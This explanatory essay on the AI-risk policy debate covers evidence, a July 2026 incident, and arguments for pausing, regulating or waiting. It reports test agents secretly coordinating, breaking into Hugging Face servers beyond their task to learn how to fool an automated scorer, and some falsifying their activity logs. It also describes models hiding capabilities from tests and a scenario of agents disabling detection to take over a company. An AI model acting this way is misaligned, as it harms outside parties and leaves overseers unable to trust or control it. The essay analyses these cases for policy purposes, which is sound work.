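Enough evidence would lead the two sides to agree, but only if each piece is independent of the others. For example, six articles about the same incident count as one piece of evidence.

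The two people must also agree on how strong the evidence is. If the sceptic thinks this kind of event is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, she should stay at 1% no matter how many occur, while the worried person still moves to 75% after the first.

Reassuring evidence would do more to narrow the disagreement. Evidence that is three times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous would lower a worried person's estimate of the risk from 50% to 25% and a sceptic's from 1% to 0.3%, which halves the gap. But good evidence of safety is hard to get. The United Nations panel warns that models may recognise tests and hide what they can do.

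Suppose that a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 20% of the time. Someone who thought a model was 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that estimate to about 17% after it passes. If dangerous models can recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 49%. The panel adds that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly see the data the companies choose to share. Anyone who distrusts the companies therefore has another reason to discount a good result.

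### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from a collection called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

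Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and the group broke into its servers.

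The agents already knew how to produce the hidden codes. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the codes, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified part of their own activity logs, though the investigators found only small trials of this.

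The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the questions that matter most for interpreting the incident. They did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

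### A warning of catastrophe or a failure of engineering

A few days after the joint report, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, published her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that she had expected to find a few agents hunting for answer keys. In the typical cheating known six months earlier, a single agent might edit the tests for its own code. She felt the attack was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover.

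She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It might recruit newer models, disable the systems meant to detect it and gradually gain control of the company. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same models. Her comparison with earlier cheating rests on documented cases, but "more than halfway" is her judgement of something nobody can measure, and the later steps are conjecture.

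Kate Klonick, a law professor, reached a very different conclusion in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She argued that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards, built its containment badly and exposed another company to harm. In her view, talk of models too powerful to contain flatters OpenAI and encourages lawmakers to choose the wrong remedies. The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, two members of the House of Representatives proposed a law that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, and liability for harm to outsiders. She wrote four weeks before the investigators published, so she did not have their evidence about how the agents had cooperated.

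*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), written by a historian of hacking and published by the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more optimistic version of the case. It compares the attack with the Morris worm, a student's program that escaped his control in 1988 and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. That accident led to an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University and, over the next 15 years or so, a patchwork of similar teams elsewhere. The historian wants similar teams for AI agents to be set up much faster.

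The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems will sometimes fail however well people manage them. He wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning some of those systems. The historian accepts Perrow's premise but concludes that people should learn from such failures and respond to them better, rather than prohibit whole categories of experiment.

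The investigators' findings support parts of both readings. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents communicated through a system not designed to keep its users apart. Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack. But poor isolation does not explain why more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in once the attack began. One OpenAI researcher suggested that they might have joined because they had been trained to work together in other settings, but the investigators had no mandate to check.

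Some people accept both readings. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people would come to see the incident as a turning point in AI safety. Klonick herself acknowledges that safety researchers can plausibly claim to have been proved right.

The dispute is mostly about what would happen with more capable agents and better containment. Some people expect careless companies to have accidents involving large-scale cooperation and deception among agents whether or not AI threatens humanity, so such an accident should barely change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. It should raise the estimate a lot for anyone who thinks this behavior would be unlikely unless alignment were failing badly.

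People disagree even about whether this was a loss of control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) describes the agents as having "gone rogue" but notes that they did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had failed to direct them for several days, but it still owned and ran the computers they depended on. The incident arguably meets the European definition of losing control but not the international report's.

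### Normal technology and AI 2027

How people interpret an incident also depends on what kind of technology they think AI is. Two publications from April 2025 set out the best-known opposing views.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. The United Nations panel gives the example of factories, which had electricity for decades before their productivity clearly rose, since owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of AI with familiar tools, such as monitoring, access limits and audits, and that governments should concentrate on making society resilient to accidents and misuse.

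*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff, meaning a jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI in months or a few years. The jump comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. The scenario has one ending in which people slow down and keep control, and another in which the AI deceives its developers and eventually kills almost everyone. Slow adoption by other businesses would do little to protect people in this scenario, because the decisive events happen inside an AI company.

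To a reader who holds the first view, the Hugging Face attack looks like an early accident with an immature product, and security engineers already know most of the remedies. A reader who finds *AI 2027* convincing will see agents deceiving their overseers inside a leading AI company, which is how both that scenario's disaster and Cotra's path to takeover begin.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say a middle ground is hard to find because people make different causal assumptions about technology and society. This fits what Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews.

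In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others from the two camps published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* setting out where they agreed. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, which would roughly match or beat the best people at all intellectual work. They agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, regarded alignment as unsolved, and supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting. They all thought it would be bad for a company to go through an intelligence explosion in secret.

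This agreement also helps explain why evidence has not brought the two camps closer on the main question. If both views predict similar events until strong AGI, most of what happens before then cannot show which is right. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, but both camps had expected AI to master most such tests. It would be more informative to see whether AI research accelerates sharply once AI systems do most of it, but by then there might be little time to act on the answer.

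### How much proof should a rule need?

Scientists also disagree about how much evidence a government should require before it regulates. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that scientific understanding rather than hype should guide AI policy. They also wanted policy to produce evidence, and suggested that governments could encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith.

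Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had criticised calls for evidence-based policy five months earlier, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence too, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Familiar and easily measured harms leave more evidence than unprecedented ones, and companies control much of the relevant information. They also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

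The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong evidence from large numbers of smokers that cigarettes caused cancer, and the industry was disputing that evidence. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The comparison shows how a company can exploit a demand for proof, but not that those who ask for proof about AI are doing so.

The two papers recommend many of the same things. Casper and his co-authors say regulation should aim first to help people identify and study the risks, and their 15 proposed goals include incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. The papers differ more in emphasis, with Bommasani and colleagues worrying about policy that runs ahead of scientific understanding and Casper's group about governments that treat missing evidence as a reason to do nothing.

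The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the concern about who controls the evidence. OpenAI invited the investigators in, chose the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues praised the company's openness and stood by their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this possibility had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

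It is also reasonable to want evidence first, because once a government has chosen a way to regulate, changing it is hard, even if it works badly. Klonick's example is the cookie notices on websites, which have survived although people know they do relatively little good. A law that forces companies to disclose information is fairly easy to correct if the danger turns out to be small. A licensing system or a long pause would be much harder to justify on the same evidence, and neither paper settles how strong the evidence for those measures would have to be.

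### Can more science prolong a controversy?

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that more research often fails to resolve a political dispute and can prolong it. Nature is so complicated that different disciplines can produce different, equally legitimate facts about the same problem. Each side can then choose the facts that suit its values. He called this an "excess of objectivity".

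One of Sarewitz's examples was a dispute over reports that genes from engineered crops had spread into Mexican maize. Ecologists tended to see a risk to a complex natural system, while molecular biologists were more inclined to question the reports' methods or doubt that the spread was harmful. Sarewitz thought the two groups disagreed because they had learned to look for different things, not because either was dishonest.

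Experts' reactions to the Hugging Face attack also reflected their specialties. The law professor wanted liability rules, and the historian of hacking wanted emergency response teams. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor interviewed in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), said OpenAI should have reassessed the risk repeatedly during the test. Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, saw the attack as showing a possible path to takeover.

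Studies of AI's effect on jobs also differ. The United Nations panel cites an American study that found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and a Danish study that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel suggests that the two countries' institutions explain the difference, but someone arguing for or against regulation could easily quote only one of the studies.

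Research has settled some narrower questions, however. OpenAI first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to find answers to their tasks. The investigators found that learning about the scorer had been the more important motive, and Cotra gave up her earlier belief about the answer keys. Sarewitz's argument applies better to the broad question of how dangerous AI is, where people must decide which facts are relevant before they can weigh them.

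His remedy fits this case less well. He wanted politicians to bring conflicts of values into the open and settle them first, and then ask scientists to help achieve the chosen goal. But in the studies of existential risk, experts disagreed mainly about forecasts and cause and effect. Two people who want to avoid extinction, and would give up the same amount of economic growth to do so, could still disagree about a pause because only one of them thinks ordinary security measures will work.

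Politicians also do not always wait for a scientific dispute to end. Platformer reported that the investigators' findings had renewed discussion of whether lawmakers should create ways to pace frontier development, and proposals for a slowdown followed. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the attack was new and that the interesting question is why this attack had such an effect. The attack's political influence may have come less from the evidence it added than from a named victim, a famous company and a story people could follow.

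## What are the cases for pausing, regulating strictly and waiting?

In early September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to halt frontier development by law. Eleven days later, Huddleston (2026) wrote in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, that people had found ways to balance the risks without shutting down innovation. Advocates of pausing, regulating and waiting have all published arguments, each of which depends on a belief about the world that could be false.

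### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The best-known early demand for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter, published that March, asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not stop. The pause, which never happened, was meant to give developers and outside experts time to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

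In October 2025 the institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures. It replaced the fixed period with two conditions. The signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports it. Signatories disagree about whether this is a ban. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Stuart Russell saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are reasonable, because the prohibition would work much like a licensing rule if developers could meet the conditions within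 a few years, but would be a ban if nobody ever could.

Sanders turned the demand into legislation. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law (U.S. Senate, 2026). The September bill, with its permanent ban and its pause, goes much further. People who break it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The sponsors say the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

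The permanent ban could apply to models that people already use, whereas the 2023 letter left existing systems alone. The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar. A system qualifies if it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so, and some current models arguably meet that description. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Some of the agents in the July attack falsified their logs, and in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make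 such weapons.

### The argument for stopping

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a much more detailed case than either open letter. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it is safe. Their argument has four premises:

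1. A superintelligent AI that nobody could control might cause human extinction, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
2. Existing methods cannot make such a system safe, and developers may well build one before better methods exist.
3. A halt would give researchers time to find those methods.
4. Governments could make a halt hold worldwide.

They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence now and keep it stopped until the danger has passed, possibly for decades.

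For the second premise, they cite easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users can still trick models into breaking the developers' rules, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. For the first, they assume a 10% chance of extinction, which they attribute to many experts, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The sceptics in the forecasting project would reject the 10% figure. But even at 0.1%, the comparison with nuclear safety gives some reason for strict precautions, because extinction would be so much worse than any reactor accident.

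The fourth premise requires the most rules and monitoring. Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so developers could not train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility.

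Limits on computing power would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need anyone's approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more capable general models, though they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

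### Would a pause achieve anything?

A common objection to a halt is that safety researchers may need more capable models to make progress. Some companies hope that AI systems will eventually do much of the alignment research, and a halt would stop work on the systems that might do it. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable enough to solve alignment may be too dangerous to trust. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on automated research, but it is less persuasive against a company that would use AI only to speed up human researchers and would check the results at each step.

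It would also be hard to agree that the conditions for ending the halt had been met. These might include a several-year record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Researchers would have to build that record on weaker systems, so a sceptic could always say that it did not carry over. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it would be too short.

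Governments or companies might also keep developing AI in secret. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide, and only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Inspectors could track the chips and interview the researchers. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but think some may appear if governments wait. They concede that leaders might one day have to either tolerate a covert project or abandon the agreement and build a superintelligence themselves.

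A halt in only one country would be even weaker. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. By that estimate, the domestic pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would gain little unless other countries joined. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, and Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But the pause would start before any agreement was reached.

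Existing chips make every version of a pause more fragile. A country that already had the hardware could break the agreement and begin training almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay that country by a decade or more, but people would also lose the safe uses of AI, so Scher and colleagues would keep the chips under inspection. If factories kept producing chips during the halt, developers would restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped, and progress could jump.

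The remaining objection is about what people would give up. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) predicts severe damage to innovation, growth and free speech. To show the stakes, it cites a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That figure is planned spending, so it is weak evidence of how much the public would gain. But the loss could be large, and some of it would be permanent, because a delayed cure can't help patients who die before it arrives.

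Casar says that his bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. These exemptions would preserve most of AI's benefits only if specialised systems proved nearly as useful as general ones, and nobody knows whether they will. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but argue that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

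A reasonable supporter of a pause should change her mind if she becomes convinced that developers can detect dangerous goals in a model before it can do irreversible damage. She would then have good reason to prefer a law that requires developers to check for such goals.

### The argument for strict regulation

The case for regulation begins with the fact that a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If an AI company worth $500 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm to society is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. Even if courts always made it pay everything it had, it would have a financial reason to spend at most $500 million a year on preventing the accident, while society would want it to spend up to $10 billion. Liability therefore works well for moderate harms and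 badly for enormous ones, which is why supporters of regulation also want testing and licensing before release.

They add that governments already do this in other industries. Regulators approve aircraft designs before airlines carry passengers in them, drug companies must present trial evidence before selling a medicine, and nuclear plants need a licence to operate. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". Bengio and colleagues modelled the safety cases in their 2024 *Science* paper on the same kind of rule. These precedents are encouraging, but they don't show how much of these industries' safety came from regulation rather than from better engineering or companies' fear of losing customers.

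Licensing proposals are as old as the demand for a pause. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), a critic's account, reports that senators and witnesses discussed licensing and audits at a hearing in May 2023. That October, seven months after its letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute joined a call for AI licensing.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a wing will bear and test it until it breaks. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will behave well in a new situation, and, as the United Nations panel warned, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Supporters of pausing and supporters of waiting both use this problem to argue against strict regulation. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. The International Center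 for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, warns that rules written under such uncertainty can forbid useful products and still fail to address the real harms.

Supporters of regulation can answer that governments can pass a law before a perfect test exists. Inspectors can already check whether a company isolates its experiments, keeps reliable logs and reports incidents, and the July attack suggests that these checks would be worthwhile. This argument justifies a good deal of regulation, but it doesn't explain how an official would decide that a very capable new model is safe enough to license. Without a valid test, the official would have to either refuse every application, which amounts to a pause, or approve models because the companies had completed the required paperwork.

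Critics also fear that regulation would protect the largest companies. Legal review and documentation cost much the same for a large firm as for a small one, so they take up a larger share of the small firm's budget. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws would cost American firms more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses paying at least $200 billion. That estimate concerns conflicting state laws, so it is a better argument for a single national law than against regulation in general.

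A legislature could also exempt small developers, and the companies that build frontier models can afford the legal costs. But if training became cheap enough for small firms to build what only the largest companies can build today, lawmakers would have to extend the rules to small firms or leave some dangerous models exempt.

Rules can also outlast the assumptions behind them. American law requires pilots to hold medical certificates, which makes no sense for software, and requires drivers to work a car's brakes by foot. In January 2018 General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months even to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without an answer. Approval for medical devices is based on a fixed design, but some diagnostic software improves as it processes data from more patients. Since December 2024 the device regulator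 has therefore let manufacturers describe planned changes in advance and get them approved together. The Center's objections also support better regulation, since it recommends rules about results, such as whether a vehicle stays in its lane, with expiry dates and regular reviews.

People who favour licensing should care a great deal about how well tests before release predict an AI system's behaviour afterwards. If the predictions stayed poor, those who think a catastrophe is fairly likely should move towards a pause, and the rest towards liability and incident reporting.

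### The argument for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics calls its policy "strategic forbearance". It argues that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause or how it will be used. Existing law covers many of the likely harms, because fraud, discrimination and unsafe products are illegal whether or not a computer is involved. Early rules often miss their target and are hard to remove, since no market process eliminates a bad law the way customers eliminate a bad product. A government that waits can still regulate later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value", and formal models of waiting try to calculate it. The Center concludes that agencies should enforce the laws they have and collect evidence before Congress writes new ones for AI.

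Other free-market organisations make similar arguments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* (2025) calls an "AI apocalypse" highly speculative and recommends that Congress focus on immediate problems, such as data security, where existing law has proved inadequate. The Cato Institute (2026) also lists existing regulation first among its principles for AI policy.

The Center's main precedent is private spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of space tourists until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the dangers in writing and get their consent. The industry grew, and the regulator can now base its standards on data from real flights.

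The precedent supports waiting only when the risk falls mostly on people who have agreed to take it, as space tourists had. Throughout the waiting period, Congress let the agency keep its power to license launches and enforce safety standards to protect everyone else. People who worry about AI are mostly worried about harm to those who never agreed to the risk, which is the kind of harm the agency could still regulate.

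Supporters of a pause can also appeal to option value. Waiting preserves the option to regulate, but an irreversible AI disaster would remove every option. Both sides want to avoid an irreversible mistake, which for Scher and colleagues would be building a superintelligence too early and for the Center would be passing a bad law. Catastrophe is far worse than a bad law, so the defence of waiting has to rest on catastrophe being very unlikely, or on there being enough warning to act. The Competitive Enterprise Institute takes roughly the first view. But someone could use an imagined catastrophe to justify almost any restriction, so it is reasonable to ask for some evidence before accepting one.

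Another objection to waiting is that it may not keep every option open, because industries become harder to regulate as they grow. R Street cites $10.3 trillion in spending as a reason not to pause, but investors, workers and whole regions may soon depend on that spending, and lawmakers would then find it much harder to restrain. Scher and colleagues add that each year of delay spreads more chips around the world.

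Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute has the opposite worry. In a Washington Examiner article, he predicts that if the Trump administration abandons its light-touch approach now, it will probably impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. Both could happen, since a government might impose many rules on minor matters and still be unable to stop a large company from releasing a dangerous model.

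A policy of waiting depends on learning from small accidents, so its advocates should reconsider if they come to believe that the first serious accident might be too large to recover from. They should also be able to say in advance what would count as a serious incident, as Congress tried to do for spaceflight, because otherwise they will always have a reason to wait for the next one.

### Where the positions overlap

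Most of these advocates want more than one measure. The 2023 letter also asked for new regulators, audits and liability for harm. The Sanders–Casar bill would follow its pause with a licensing system that requires developers to submit plans before starting work and to get approval before release. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on an enforceable deal to end the AI race.

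Advocates of waiting have also shifted their position. In October 2026, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono accepted that a federal AI law could do good if it overrode state laws. In November, after the midterm elections, he saw a chance for light-touch regulation that would address the main concerns and survive a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he also welcomed the companies' voluntary accord with the White House, though he thought it left questions open.

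The International Center for Law & Economics wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design and train models, so its version of waiting requires a new law. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, also want Congress to act instead of the states, but decisively, to control the technology. Both camps could therefore support the idea of a single federal law, but they would disagree about how strict it should be.

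Some proposals deliberately take a middle position. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two other House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would direct a federal agency to publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that Congress begin with national security and transparency and let states experiment in the meantime. The Institute for Law & AI, in *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*, promotes a policy called "radical optionality", under which governments would make drastic efforts to keep their options open in case AI transforms society. Amodei's plan for pacing and the oversight bills of December 2026 also fall somewhere in between.

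In May, Frazier (2026) wrote in *The End of the AI Binary* that the old division between people who wanted rapid deployment and "doomers" who demanded extensive testing was collapsing. He was right that the labels fit badly, but people who agree on a first step can still disagree about what should follow. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building between countries, which many supporters of light regulation could accept, but would continue until governments had stopped all training above the proposed limit.

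## Can people who agree on the risk still choose different policies?

They can, because knowing the size of a risk does not tell anyone how much of it a policy would remove or what the policy would cost. A short formula separates these questions for a delay in AI development. Let

- p be the chance of a catastrophe without the delay,
- r be the share of that risk which the delay would remove,
- L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, and
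- c be the cost of the delay.

The delay reduces the expected loss by p × r × L, so it is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than c.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 years of world output and the delay would cost 5% of one year's output, so L is 100 and c is 0.05. If the delay would remove a tenth of the risk, it breaks even when p is 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 0.5%. Anyone who puts the risk higher than that should favour the delay.

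Suppose two people agree that p is 5%. The first thinks the delay would remove 10% of the risk, so she expects it to save 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 years of output, ten times its cost. The second thinks it would remove only 0.5% of the risk, so he expects it to save 0.025 years of output, half its cost, and opposes it. At this p, the delay is worth its cost only if r, the share of the risk it removes, is above 1%.

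A higher value for L would not necessarily make them agree. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of an average person's consumption. If L is 180, the second person expects the delay to save 0.045 years of output and still narrowly opposes it.

A delay can also make a catastrophe more likely, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead. If it would raise the risk by 2%, then r is −2%, and the delay causes an expected loss of 0.1 years of output on top of its other losses. Someone who believes a delay would raise the risk should oppose it more strongly the more dangerous she thinks AI is.

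### How much risk would a delay remove?

People rarely state a value for r, but some forecasts imply one. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if companies develop superhuman AI at full speed and about 40% if the government caps the risk each company can take. The cap removes 35 of the 75 percentage points, so r is about 47%. A reader could accept the 75% and still put r close to zero if she thought safety researchers would achieve little in the extra time the cap gave them.

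The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. His companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), shows how r could be negative even without a rival. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of each month spent living with existing ones. Slower development gives researchers more time to prepare for each new model, but it also adds months of exposure to imperfectly safe ones. In his main scenario, fitted to the AI Futures Project's figures, each month of ordinary safety work makes all later development about 8% less dangerous, and delay is worthwhile. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, it would only add exposure.

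### When time reveals the danger

A delay can also give people time to find out whether the technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. The model assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

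In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when

G > μ × λ × η × D.

G is the extra output the sector would gain this year. On the other side, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. D is everything the sector would then lose, discounted to today's value.

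Acemoglu and Lensman start with a μ of 20%, a λ of 5% and an η of 50%. Their product is 0.5%, so a sector should adopt at once only if this year's gain is more than 0.5% of D. μ falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year.

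If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the damage grows as fast as the technology improves. At their discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times the first year's loss, while one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times the first year's loss. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay makes little difference to them.

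The result depends on the assumption that a disaster would cost a sector more than the new technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

### When only use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans (2024) changes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, arguing that some harms appear only when many people use a technology. A laboratory test may show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, but not how students and teachers will adapt over several years.

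His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover a harm before the second. If they can then stop using it, the expected value of full adoption is

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b,

where μ is again the chance that AI is harmful and β is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of using AI now. The last is the benefit of continuing to use it if it proves safe.

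Suppose that the benefit of AI (b) is 1, the damage if it proves harmful (d) is 3, the discount factor (β) is 0.9 and the probability of harm (μ) is 35%. Using AI in the first period then has an expected value of 1 − 1.05, or −0.05. The 65% chance that AI proves safe adds 0.585 from the second period, so full adoption is worth 0.535. A regulator who expects AI to do slightly more harm than good in the first period should therefore still adopt it to learn whether it is safe.

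The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period for this regulator and for a more optimistic one. It assumes that laboratory tests would detect a real harm 80% of the time. (Two formulas in Gans's draft contain slips, so these figures use his payoffs directly.)

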